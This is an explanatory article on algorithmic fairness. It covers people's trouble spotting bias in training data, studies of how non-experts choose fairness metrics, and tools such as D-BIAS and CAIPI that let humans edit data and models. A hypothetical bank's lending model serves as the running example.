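People have more trouble finding bias in training data than in outputs. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* reports three online experiments in which a total of 769 people saw a prototype system for recognising emotions in faces. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* explains that in some versions, every happy face in the training data was white and every unhappy face was Black. Such data could teach a model to treat race as a sign of emotion, but participants generally didn't notice the pattern and judged the system mainly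 by its performance. So if a bank shows customers a sample of its training records and nobody complains, that is little evidence that the records are fair.

Good labels may even hide a problem. In an earlier experiment described by Penn State, people trusted a system more when they saw that its training images had high-quality labels. When the system later showed signs of bias, some aspects of their trust fell but others stayed high.

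### Turning suspicions into measurements

Even a well-founded report does not show how common a bias is. Kim and colleagues' participants were trying to provoke the models, so their 63% success rate does not measure how often bias appears in ordinary conversations. Similarly, the consumer group's 10-point gap applies only to its 200 invented applications. If the bank receives fewer borderline cases than the group wrote, age will change fewer decisions in practice. Measuring how many would require a sample of real applications.

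Auditors who try many comparisons also find false patterns. Suppose the group tests 20 characteristics that make no difference to the model, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than once in 20 audits. The group then has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Auditors can guard against this by treating the first finding as a hypothesis and testing it again on new applications.

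A mixed team has an advantage here because people with direct experience of a bias can suggest what to test and explain why an output is harmful, while statisticians can choose the sample and check whether the pattern holds. At Twitter, users suspected racial bias, the company's researchers measured it, and the bounty's entrants then raised concerns about age, disability and language. A team can also record dissenting views instead of settling every case by majority vote, so that if two people recognise a slur that ten others do not, their judgement is kept.

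Developers who receive an audit need more than a list of failures. Four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what the auditors had tested, how they had produced each finding, and whether the same attack would still work after a repair. The bank should therefore keep the consumer group's paired applications and rerun them on each new version of the model. It should also add new pairs each time, because engineers could equalize the results for the original 200 without removing the bias.

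## Deciding which differences are unfair

The consumer group designed its audit to test whether differences in treatment were justified, using paired applications that differed only in age. Most measured gaps are harder to judge, including the 9.3-point selection gap of the bank's equal-errors model. Developers usually decide which gaps are unfair themselves, by picking one or two protected attributes, a familiar metric and a customary threshold. Some researchers now let people who could be affected by a model's decisions make these choices.

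### Why people accept some gaps

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung et al., 2026) asked 85 people, most with some technical training, to imagine a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one version, a model trained only on Race A is right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B is right 78% of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one that is right 88% of the time for both races, one that is right 83% of the time for both, and one that is right 88% of the time for Race A and 78% for Race B.

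Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when they knew nothing about those models. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They also seemed to consider the cause of the difference. If the race with worse results also had less training data, which could explain those results, the preference for keeping the difference was no longer statistically significant.

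Developers should not simply adopt these ratings as policy. The 88% system would diagnose Race B patients more accurately without reducing accuracy for Race A, and it is hard to see why that would be unfair. Tong and colleagues suspect that participants used the separate models' results as the baseline for judging everything else.

Other studies differ on which metric people prefer. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause found in 2019 that equal selection rates came closest to people's idea of fairness in predicting crime and skin cancer. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues interviewed 12 people and found no agreement among them. For ethical reasons, they did not interview parents who had dealt with the local child welfare system, who are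 some of the people with most at stake.

### Four steps to a group's choice

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure for turning such disagreement into a decision. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. The researchers tried the procedure with 18 people aged 18 to 47 who had no background in AI, using a model that rated applicants in the German Credit dataset, a public collection of 1,000 records, as good or bad credit risks.

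Each participant first spent an hour with a researcher and an interactive display that explained eight metrics. They could see which applicants a metric counted and change a prediction to see how the result changed. The researcher then asked them to rank their three favourite metrics, say how much unfairness they would tolerate, and explain their reasons. The researchers formed three teams of six, splitting up people with similar preferences so that there would be something to negotiate. In another hour-long session, each team reviewed the definitions and then had to agree unanimously on a metric, using any method it liked.

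Three metrics dominated the individual choices:

- *Conditional statistical parity* compares groups' selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as their job or credit history. Seven people put it first.
- *Counterfactual fairness* changes the protected attribute in one person's record, leaves everything else alone, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. Six people put it first.
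- *Consistency* checks whether the model gives similar people the same answer, here by comparing each applicant with the five most similar ones. Five people put it first, including two who ranked it equal with counterfactual fairness.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds each received one first-place ranking. Nobody ranked equal selection rates first, although Luo and colleagues describe this metric as the most widely used in fairness research. People may want different things from a lender than from a court or a clinic, which could explain the contrast with the 2019 result.

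The most popular choice can make the bank's gap disappear without changing a single decision. Suppose the bank splits its 8,000 past applicants by whether they have substantial savings:

| Applicants | Experienced: selected / total | Young: selected / total | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 2,000 / 4,000 | 200 / 400 | 50% and 50% |
| Without savings | 600 / 2,000 | 480 / 1,600 | 30% and 30% |
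| All | 2,600 / 6,000 | 680 / 2,000 | 43.3% and 34% |

The model treats both groups equally among people with similar savings. But young workers have had less time to save, so savings are partly a proxy for age. One participant raised this objection about credit history and employment. Anyone who chooses a metric that compares similar people still has to decide which variables may justify a difference.

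Counterfactual fairness has a different weakness in that it detects direct use of a protected attribute but misses proxies for it. A model that doesn't take an applicant's age as an input will pass the test perfectly, even if it infers age from postcodes and savings. The metric therefore works better alongside a comparison of groups.

All three teams chose such a combination. Team 1 eliminated options by majority vote until it split three to three. It then agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and use counterfactual fairness to reconsider cases in which someone complained. In Team 2, everyone defended their favourites and nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The team compromised on conditional statistical parity followed by both counterfactual fairness and consistency. Team 3, with one member absent, held a debate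 led by two people and put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

Combining fairness metrics gives everyone part of what they want, but it can delay the choice between them. A model may pass one test and fail the other, and even if developers rank the metrics, they still have to decide how much of the second to give up for a small gain in the first.

Luo and colleagues also scored participants' individual preferences, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity scored 36, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Yet every team adopted counterfactual fairness and only one kept consistency. In Team 1, a participant had argued that consistency was harder to explain because it requires defining what makes two applicants "neighbours". With three small teams, it is impossible to tell how much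 of the difference between the individual scores and the teams' decisions came from better arguments during discussion and how much from more forceful speakers.

### Whom to protect, and how strictly

People may also want different metrics for different characteristics. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people without AI expertise for individual sessions of nearly two hours, again about credit. Participants selected the features (items in an applicant's record) they did not want the model to discriminate on. They then chose a metric and a threshold for each feature, and reconsidered their priorities.

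The 26 participants in the analysis selected about six of the 20 features on average. Gender and foreign-worker status were each chosen by 21 people, and age by 20, much as an expert would expect. But 15 also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number, 12 chose the number of dependents, and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. All but one participant selected both legally protected or sensitive features and ordinary ones. One participant called the use of telephone numbers "just nonsense", and others did not want a model to judge people's reasons for borrowing.

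These choices produced 128 feature-metric pairs. Participants used counterfactual fairness 31 times and their own metrics 28 times, but never used equal selection rates. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. Ten participants changed their priorities at the end, so a single survey would have recorded some answers that they later revised.

Participants set strict thresholds. For the most common pairings of fairness metric and attribute, the average tolerance ranged from 3.2% for equalized odds on foreign-worker status to 6% for counterfactual fairness on age. Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with a common development standard of about 10% and a legal benchmark of 20%. The comparison is rough, because the legal benchmark is the four-fifths rule, which limits the ratio between selection rates rather than the difference. If the bank selects 43.3%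 of experienced workers, that rule allows a gap of only 8.7 percentage points, which is tighter than the 10% standard. Participants also set their thresholds without having to accept a downside, such as more unpaid loans. They might be less strict if a smaller gap meant a higher interest rate.

The researchers excluded four people who judged fairness by whether the model used the right information about an applicant's ability to repay. That made sense in a study of outcomes, but a bank consulting its customers would hear the same view and could not exclude it.

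In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before showing them any metrics. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants used a purpose-built tool to turn their ideas into measurable criteria, and the researchers wrote code for ideas the tool could not handle.

The participants created 47 criteria. Fifteen used an existing metric, eight combined existing metrics and six were new formulas for judging outcomes. The other 18 concerned which information the model may use and how much weight it may give each item. One person wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas the usual analysis of this dataset protects only the young. Two people required the model to satisfy both equal selection rates and counterfactual fairness. People who would not choose equal selection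 rates alone may therefore still want them as part of a stricter test.

Ten of the 18 process rules banned certain features, such as gender, from training. This often fails to equalise outcomes, because proxies for those features remain. But an applicant may object to a lender using her gender at all, even if banning it changes nobody's result. Before acting on such a rule, the bank should ask its author whether the concern is outcomes or the use of the feature itself, because only a concern about outcomes requires the bank to look for proxies as well.

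### Whether people understand the metrics

A person can express a preference through a metric only if they know what it measures. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this with FairAware, a dashboard that shows four fairness metrics for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They invented candidates and planted biases in the data, for instance by giving women fewer skills on average. Thirty-five human-resources employees and 35 job seekers took part online, spending about 17 minutes on tasks with the dashboard.

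Before and after the tasks, participants answered nine questions worth 12.5 points in total. Some tested facts, such as what an impact ratio of 0.75 means. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Other questions required participants to predict how the dashboard would behave or explain something in their own words. The explanations were worth nearly half the points. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Participants also rated how well they thought they understood the tool.

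Participants' confidence was only weakly correlated with their understanding (0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the most confident people always understood most). Familiarity with fairness metrics correlated much more strongly with confidence (0.51) than with understanding (0.20). Among the extreme cases, Verheyden and colleagues describe four people who were confident but scored poorly, and five who gave good answers but rated themselves modestly. The human-resources employees did not understand the metrics significantly better than the job seekers did.

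Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. Understanding did not predict who succeeded, but time spent on the task did. The dashboard displays each group's scores, so a user can find the lowest one without knowing what it measures, but choosing between metrics requires that knowledge.

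Participants in the study by Luo, Ghanta and colleagues did much better, averaging 88.9 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts. Their test was multiple-choice, so they could recognise or guess answers, while six of FairAware's nine questions were open-ended. They had also spent an hour and a half with a researcher who could answer their questions. The scores are not comparable, but they give some reason to think that time and help can remedy poor understanding.

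How well people understand a fairness rule also varies with their education. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, explained one of four hiring rules to each of 349 people and tested whether they could apply it. The average score was 53%. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school, after allowing for which rule they saw. It is therefore a serious limitation of *I think this is fair* that 29 of the 30 people recruited had a degree.

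### Should understanding decide whose view counts?

Verheyden and colleagues propose that anyone combining stakeholders' preferences into a policy should give more weight to people who understand the metrics. For group discussions, they suggest briefly testing participants, then teaching them whatever they got wrong.

Efficiency is not the only reason to weight votes. Suppose a job seeker wants equal treatment but reads a scale backwards. Her vote supports the opposite of what she wants, so counting it in full does not help her. Confident people with the same misunderstanding could also mislead a whole group, and in the EARN study a few speakers dominated one team.

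However, weighting could take influence from the people biased systems harm most. Imagine a panel of ten graduates who average 60% on the test and ten people without a high-school diploma who average 46%, the difference Saha and colleagues found. If votes are weighted by score, the graduates get 57% of the total. If the panel used a pass mark of 50% instead, and everyone scored their group's average, the ten people without a diploma would have no vote. FairAware's results are somewhat reassuring because job seekers and human-resources employees scored about the same, but its background questionnaire had no question about education.

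Saha and colleagues also found that people who understood a rule less well were slightly less likely to object to it. They warn that major problems could go uncorrected if the people least able to follow the metrics are also the least likely to protest. Weighting objections by how well people understand the rule would further reduce these people's influence.

Who writes the test also matters. Verheyden and colleagues say that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, and that reading it as a sign of fairness is a dangerous misunderstanding. But by their own dashboard's definition, a ratio near 1 means nearly equal selection rates, so people who read it as a sign of fairness would be right. If specialists can misread the ratio, a bank should be slow to take away anyone's vote because their answers don't match the test's answer key.

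The stronger objection is that part of the decision doesn't depend on the knowledge the test measures. A rejected applicant may know exactly how a wrongful refusal harmed her without being able to define equalized odds, so her view of which mistakes are worse should count in full. Her choice of formula does depend on understanding the metric, so a wrong answer on the test is a good reason to explain the metric again and let her reconsider, as Verheyden and colleagues' suggestion of teaching would allow.

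The bank could avoid much of the difficulty by asking about consequences instead of metrics. A panel could choose between the equal-errors and equal-selection models by discussing who, under each model, would receive a mortgage they could not repay, without learning either metric's name. The bank's analysts would then turn the panel's answer into a formula and show members which applicants' results would change, so that they could object if the formula did not match their answer.

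## Repairing data and models through human edits

A panel's answer takes effect only when someone edits the data or the model. Engineers usually use automatic methods that make one chosen metric more equal across groups. Researchers have also built tools that let a person decide what to change. The person might edit a diagram of causes and effects, adjust how much each factor counts, or give feedback when the model bases an answer on a bad reason.

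### Editing a causal graph

A gap between groups can have a cause other than bias. Ghai and Mueller (2022), in *D-BIAS*, give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the overall admission rates were 44% for men and 30% for women. Women had typically applied to more competitive departments, and when researchers accounted for this, they found a small bias in women's favour. An automatic repair that equalized the overall rates would have ignored this difference in applications. D-BIAS instead shows a person the routes by which a protected attribute may affect an outcome and lets them decide which are unfair.

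The tool starts with a table in which each row describes one person. In the *discovery* stage, a program called the PC algorithm links every variable to every other. It removes a link if a statistical test finds the two variables independent, and then tries to turn the remaining links into arrows from cause to effect. The tool also estimates the strength of each arrow. For a numerical variable y it uses the formula

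y = Σ βᵢxᵢ + ε,

where the xᵢ are the variables with arrows into y, βᵢ is the strength of each arrow, and ε is a constant.

In the *refinement* stage, the person corrects the map by adding, removing or reversing arrows, and the tool shows whether each change makes the map fit the data better or worse. When Ghai and Mueller tested the algorithm on 4,000 invented job candidates, using data whose true causal links they knew, it drew a false link between test scores and grades. They suspect this happened because they had left scholastic aptitude, a common cause of both, out of the table.

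In the *debiasing* stage, the person deletes an arrow or uses a slider to weaken it. The tool then *simulates* new data. It leaves most columns alone and recalculates only the variables at the end of an edited arrow and everything further downstream:

new y = Σ αᵢβᵢxᵢ + ε + Σ (1 − αᵢ)βᵢrᵢ.

The person's edit sets αᵢ, which is 1 for an untouched arrow, 0.65 for one weakened by 35%, and 0 for a deleted one. The last term replaces the lost influence with rᵢ, a random number drawn from a distribution with the same mean and spread as xᵢ.

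Suppose weekly working hours depend only on gender, coded 1 for men and 0 for women, with ε = 36 and β = 6. Men then work 42 hours and women 36. If 70% of the people are men, the random term r averages 0.7. Deleting the arrow from gender to working hours gives both groups an average of 36 + 6 × 0.7, or 40.2 hours, with random variation between individuals. Without r, deleting the arrow would give everyone exactly 36 hours. Weakening the arrow by 75% instead leaves a gap of 1.5 hours between men and women. The tool then rescales each recalculated variable to keep its overall distribution close to the original.

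Ghai and Mueller's main example uses 3,000 records from the 1994 US census to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the sample, 31% of men and 12% of women earned that much. The algorithm had drawn an arrow from marital status to gender, which Ghai and Mueller reversed because marriage cannot determine someone's sex. They then found four paths from gender to income. They kept the arrow from working hours to income, which they considered socially desirable, and deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employment and working hours.

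In the new data, 21% of women earn more than $50,000, and the gap between men and women is about 6 points. The rescaling keeps the total number of high earners roughly constant, so the men's share must have fallen to about 27%.

The table compares this result with two others. "Before" means that Ghai and Mueller only removed the protected attribute before training a model. The outcome gap describes the data, while the error gaps and accuracy describe a model trained on it. A false negative occurs when the model fails to predict the outcome for a person who has it.

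| Data and attribute | Outcome gap, points | False negative gap, points | False positive gap, points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hiring, gender | 11.1 → 1.7 | 14.3 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.6 | 77% → 77% |
| Census income, gender | 19.3 → 6.2 | 18.0 → 2.3 | 22.5 → 1.9 | 82% → 75% |
| COMPAS, race | 12.1 → 11.1 | 23.1 → 0.7 | 16.9 → 1.6 | 67% → 63% |

The fall in accuracy on the census data is larger than it looks. Only about a quarter of the sample earned more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would also be right about 75% of the time. The edited model does find some high earners, though. Its F1 score fell only from 0.69 to 0.63, and a model that found none would score zero.

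How much the lost accuracy matters depends on what the labels record. Ghai and Mueller measured accuracy against the original labels. If those labels are the opinions of prejudiced hiring managers, a model's predictions should differ from some of them. But if they record who repaid a mortgage, the simulated table contains repayments that never happened, and a bank that trains a model on it may lend to people who cannot repay.

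A user who doesn't want to accept the full loss can make a smaller edit. When Ghai and Mueller deleted only the arrow from gender to marital status and weakened the other two, the census gap fell to 9 points instead of 6.

On the COMPAS data, D-BIAS did little to equalize outcomes. Ghai and Mueller deleted the arrows from race to prior offences and to the seriousness of the charge, but the gap in recorded reoffending shrank by only one point. The error gaps almost disappeared, so the resulting model resembles the bank's equal-errors model. Ghai and Mueller suggest that D-BIAS can fail to close a gap because a proxy is missing from the table or because its simple formulas do not capture the real relationships. Some of the improvement in error rates may also come from the simulation, since outcomes generated by a formula are more regular than real ones.

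Eight graduate students and two software engineers tried D-BIAS, most of them computer scientists with no background in fairness. All completed five tasks, including finding proxies and debiasing the census data, with a moderator available to help. They also tried a mock automatic tool that debiased the data at the press of a button. They rated D-BIAS higher than the automatic tool for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding.

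Ghai and Mueller's study can't show whether people repair data better than an algorithm does, because they programmed the automatic tool to display exactly the results that D-BIAS achieves when someone deletes every unfair arrow. Since both tools displayed the same improvement, the higher trust in D-BIAS came from taking part in the repair.

*FairLay-ML* (2024) presents software that suggests remedies itself, retrains the model and lets the user check the new accuracy and fairness before saving anything. The software also tests for counterfactual fairness. In *FAIRPLAI* (2025), Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues add privacy to the choices that need human judgement. They warn that differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals' records, can make disparities worse, and that fairness repairs often need the sensitive data that privacy rules restrict.

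### Adjusting weights and labels

A loan applicant may not know how to draw a causal graph but may have a firm opinion about a particular decision. Tools for these users show one case at a time and let them say which factors should have counted, or just whether the decision was fair.

Repairing data and models through human edits grew out of *explanatory debugging*. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first framework to use explanations for this kind of interaction. Its demonstration system, EluciDebug, sorted emails into work and personal, showed people which words had led to each classification, and let them raise or lower each word's importance.

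Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to loans in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*. Their model used logistic regression, which multiplies each item in an application by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability of acceptance. Suppose being a foreign national contributes −0.8 to an applicant's total and the other items contribute 0.3. The total is −0.5, which converts to 38%, so the model rejects the application. If a user reduces the penalty to −0.2, the total rises to 0.1 and the probability to 52%, so the model accepts the application.

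The researchers trained the model on real decisions from a financial company. In the original data, foreigners had an impact ratio of 0.854 compared with citizens. In the model's decisions, the ratio was 0.718, below the four-fifths threshold. This bias arose during training and had not been deliberately introduced.

The analysis covered 388 people, mostly in Europe, who spent 20 minutes examining up to 300 applications. They could mark decisions as fair or unfair and change the weights, but could not see the effect of their changes. The researchers did not tell them that nationality was the problem.

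When the researchers averaged everyone's suggested weights, the impact ratio rose to 0.814, just above the threshold. But of the 230 people who changed weights, 115 made edits that raised the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and 115 made edits that lowered it, to an average of 0.63. A bank that asked just one of them to repair the model would have had an even chance of making it worse by this measure.

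The pooled result also does not show that the averaged weights would treat later applicants more fairly, because the researchers applied them only to applications that people had edited.

The two halves did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ on other items, such as credit risk and the type of loan. Anyone trying to remove a bias by adjusting the obvious variable could therefore miss the weights that matter most. Many participants probably had a different aim. When describing how they judged fairness, they most often mentioned whether the applicant could afford the loan. Of all their "unfair" marks, 57.6% were on citizens the model had accepted and only 14.4% were on foreigners it had rejected.

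*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to a public loan dataset and a more complex model that combines many decision trees. The researchers also let participants change labels. If a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers added the application to the training data with the outcome reversed and retrained the model.

In the first study, 58 people without a background in AI gave feedback without seeing its effects. Pooling their feedback improved fairness slightly. Depending on the method, the impact ratio rose from 0.46 to about 0.47 for age and from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender. Differences in true positive rates shrank by about 7% on average. But both impact ratios stayed below 0.8, and accuracy fell from 66.6% to between 65% and 66.1%. About a quarter of the participants gave feedback that made the gender ratio worse.

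Taka and colleagues thought that people might do better if they could see the results, so their second study retrained a personal model after every correction. The 66 participants saw how the impact ratio and the average gap in error rates had changed, and could undo their last edit. The researchers later pooled the feedback into one model:

| Attribute | Impact ratio before feedback | After label changes | After label and weight changes |
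|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

With the weight changes included, every ratio fell. The ratio for gender met the four-fifths standard before people corrected the model but not afterwards. Accuracy also fell, from 69.9% to 68.0%.

Pooling the edits may be part of the cause. Each participant saw how their edits affected a personal model, but nobody saw what would happen when the researchers combined all the edits. Everyone also received the applications in the same order, so many people labelled the same ones, sometimes in opposite ways. The personal models did somewhat better on age, where the average gap in error rates shrank slightly, but their impact ratio for age fell, which made them less fair on that metric.

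Reversing labels can also unintentionally harm a group. If participants mark loan approvals as unfair because the loans look unaffordable, and many of the approved applicants are young, a model trained on the reversed labels learns to reject more young people. Taka and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the interest in affordability that both groups of researchers observed.

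The feedback may not have failed by the participants' own standards. Before the task, 31 of the 66 said people should receive the same treatment whether or not the law protects them, which is closer to counterfactual fairness than to equal selection rates. The pooled models scored about the same on counterfactual fairness as the original. If a bank collects corrections before agreeing on a fairness criterion, it cannot tell a bad correction from an honest disagreement.

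Participants had only 20 minutes, and many complained that the task was confusing or rushed. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour.

### Correcting a model's reasons

In *explanatory interactive learning*, the model shows its reasons along with its answer, and a person can correct either. Labels alone can show that an answer is wrong but not why. They also don't help when the answer is right but the reason is bad, as when a model recognises a doctor in a photograph because the person is a man.

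Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced the method with a procedure called CAIPI:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples available.
2. Pick an unlabelled example, usually one that the model finds difficult.
3. Show a person the model's prediction and the parts of the example that most influenced it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have mattered.
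5. For each part marked, make several *counterexamples*, which are copies of the example with that part changed and the label left alone.
6. Add the example and its copies to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose a lending model correctly predicts that an applicant will not repay, but the explanation lists her postcode as a main reason. A loan officer marks the postcode as irrelevant. The system then adds three copies of her application to the training data, with different postcodes but all labelled "does not repay". Since the postcode varies while the label stays the same, the model is less likely to rely on it. But the copies keep her savings unchanged, so if savings are also a proxy for her age, the model can still use them.

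Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on small pictures of clothing. They added a patch to a corner of every picture, and in the training set the patch's shade indicated the type of clothing. In the test set the shade was random, and a model that relied on the patch was right only 48% of the time. With one counterexample per training picture, its accuracy rose to 82%, and with several it passed 85%.

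However, a program made these corrections, supplying complete and correct ones for every training picture. A person would have to make tens of thousands of judgements to do the same. How well the method works also depends on the model. In another test, corrections steered one type of classifier towards the intended rule but barely affected a second type that was poorly suited to learning simple rules.

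In simple cases, people can notice when a model relies on the wrong evidence. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated model learning to classify tiny black-and-white images. The predictions were the same each time, but the explanations changed. When the model appeared to rely on the right pixels, 65% of the students believed it had learned the correct rule, compared with 12% when it appeared to rely on the wrong ones. The students knew the correct rule in advance, whereas people judging loan or job applications usually do not.

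Another method leaves the data alone and changes the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. It is called "right for the right reasons". Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, give the loss as the sum of three terms:

- Right answers: − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log(ŷₙₖ)
- Right reasons: λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d Aₙ_d (∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log(ŷₙₖ))²
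- Regularization: λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The *right answers* term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The label yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k for that example. The penalty is 0.22 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, and 0.69 if it gives 0.5.

The *right reasons* term contains the person's correction. Each example has many inputs, such as the pixels of a picture, and Aₙ_d is 1 if the person has marked input d as irrelevant and 0 if not. The expression in brackets measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in that input. The term penalizes the square of this response for marked inputs, so a response of 0.3 to a marked pixel adds a penalty of 0.09λ₁. Unmarked inputs add no penalty, however much the model relies on them.

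The *regularization* term penalises large values of the model's parameters, θᵢ, to stop the model from memorising the training data. Developers choose λ₁ and λ₂, which set how much good reasons and small parameters matter relative to correct answers. Unlike CAIPI, this method works only with models for which a computer can calculate these responses, such as neural networks.

In a February 2026 study, Satriani and colleagues tested both methods, and a combination of them, on a model that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Such models often rely on the background instead of the person. The dataset had 1,830 pictures, each of one person, and 257 of them formed the test set. The first author labelled half the pictures male and half female. In each round the researchers corrected the model on five pictures, chosen either because its predictions for them were uncertain or because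 they were confident and correct.

The table gives the baseline and five of the 22 settings tested. The last column shows how much of the importance in the model's explanations fell outside the person.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of errors that were on women | Importance placed on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 74.6% | 53.8% | 74% |
| CAIPI, unsure pictures, 1 counterexample each | 75.4% | 52.8% | 70% |
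| CAIPI, unsure pictures, 5 each | 71.2% | 48.7% | 82% |
| CAIPI, confident pictures, 5 each | 66.1% | 52.0% | 58% |
| Right reasons, confident pictures | 71.1% | 52.6% | 67% |
| Both methods, confident pictures, 1 each | 73.3% | 52.9% | 51% |

The corrections moved the model's focus towards the person, most clearly when the researchers combined the methods. The evidence that the corrections reduced gender bias is much weaker. On 257 pictures, the baseline made about 65 errors, roughly 35 on women and 30 on men. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about six times in ten, so there may have been little gender bias in the errors to remove. The most accurate setting made only about two fewer errors than the baseline, both on women.

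Satriani and colleagues offer CAIPI with confident pictures and five counterexamples as an example of better balance, but this model made more errors than the baseline on both women (about 45) and men (about 42). The split looks more even because errors on men rose faster. The setting with the most equal split placed more importance on the background than the baseline did, so more equal errors did not come with better reasons. In five of the 22 settings, the women's share of errors rose.

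The study also involved no human corrections. Satriani and colleagues instead used *segmentation masks*, which mark the pixels that belong to the person, and treated everything outside them as irrelevant. Someone giving feedback by hand would probably draw a rough box. The masks also included clothing, so the corrections could not teach the model to ignore stereotyped clothes, although a human reviewer might have objected to the model relying on them.

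FairCaipi, which Heidrich, Slany and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts CAIPI to fairness. A user who sees a protected attribute among the reasons for a prediction can correct the explanation, and the system retrains the model to rely on that attribute less. In their experiments, the method did better on both fairness and predictive performance than an established technique for adjusting data before training. As with other corrections of this kind, the user has to recognise proxies for the protected attribute as well as the attribute itself.

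### Careless and malicious edits

Any tool that lets people weaken an unfair influence may also let them strengthen one. Ghai and Mueller showed this with the census data by doubling the strength of the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income. The share of women earning more than $50,000 fell from 12% to 1%, while the men's share rose from 31% to 38%, widening the gap from 19 to 37 percentage points. Similar edits to their invented hiring data widened the gap from 11 to 27 points.

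A person can do harm less visibly by leaving an unfair arrow in place, either knowingly or because they believe it is fair. The finished data then look as if someone had checked them. Ghai and Mueller deleted the arrow from gender to working hours, but another user might see shorter hours as a free choice and keep it. The two users would produce different data from the same table, and the tool could not determine which was right.

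Ghai and Mueller recommend choosing users carefully and checking the log of their edits. A log makes it easy to spot someone who doubles the effect of gender on income. It is less useful for identifying the 115 people in Nakao and colleagues' study who worsened the impact ratio, because they may have had good intentions and their weights for nationality were similar to everyone else's.

Taka and colleagues consider discarding feedback from people who consistently make a model less fair. They acknowledge that what counts as bad feedback depends on the fairness metric. If developers keep only the edits that make selection rates more equal, they have already chosen that definition of fairness, and participants who hold another view will have no influence. Users who see that a system disregards their corrections may also stop giving them, which is why Teso and colleagues list "always honoring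 feedback" among the principles of explanatory debugging.

A bank could avoid part of this conflict by proposing and approving edits in separate steps. Its staff would first agree on a criterion, then test each batch of edits on applications that nobody had seen while editing, and compare the results for every group. If an edit made the results worse, they could show the person who proposed it which applicants had received a different decision. That person might withdraw the edit or point out a harm that the criterion didn't cover. Testing the pooled model before release would also have revealed the decline in Taka and colleagues' second study.

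### What each kind of edit asks people to know

Editing a causal graph demands the most knowledge. The person has to judge whether one variable affects another, and then whether that influence is fair. For the bank, someone would need to know why young workers have less in savings, and whether having less makes people more likely to default. An experienced credit analyst could probably answer both questions. But applicants should also have a say in whether the bank may hold low savings against young workers, so it may work best to have an analyst draw the graph and a group that includes applicants decide which arrows to cut.

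Changing a weight is harder than it looks. A user has to know how much an item should count relative to all the others, and the effect on any group depends on how that item varies with the rest. Participants in the study by Nakao and colleagues could not work this out by looking at individual applications. Weights are better suited to people who can test a change immediately and see its effect on every group.

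Marking a decision as unfair requires the least technical knowledge, since the person needs only an opinion about one case. However, the consequences are the hardest to foresee because they depend on how the training procedure generalizes from the reversed label. A bank could also ask for the reason. If an applicant writes that the model did not account for her parental leave, engineers can correct that mistake directly instead of relying on the model to learn the correction from one changed label.

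To correct a model's reasons, a person must know which information has no bearing on the answer. Almost anyone could identify an irrelevant patch in the corner of a picture, but it is much harder to judge a variable that is both informative and unfair. For example, a loan officer who marks savings as irrelevant is making a decision about fairness, even though the tool treats it as a factual correction.

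## How bias passes between human labels, models and users

People shape models when they label examples or rate answers, though less deliberately than when they edit the models themselves. Other people then use the resulting model for advice, and may pick up its errors and pass them on in the labels they write for the next model.

### From ratings to behaviour

A developer building a filter for abusive posts pays people to label several thousand posts and trains a model to predict the labels. Usually a few people rate each post, and the developer keeps only the majority verdict or the average. If three of five raters call a post abusive, the training data record it as abusive and leave out the other two ratings.

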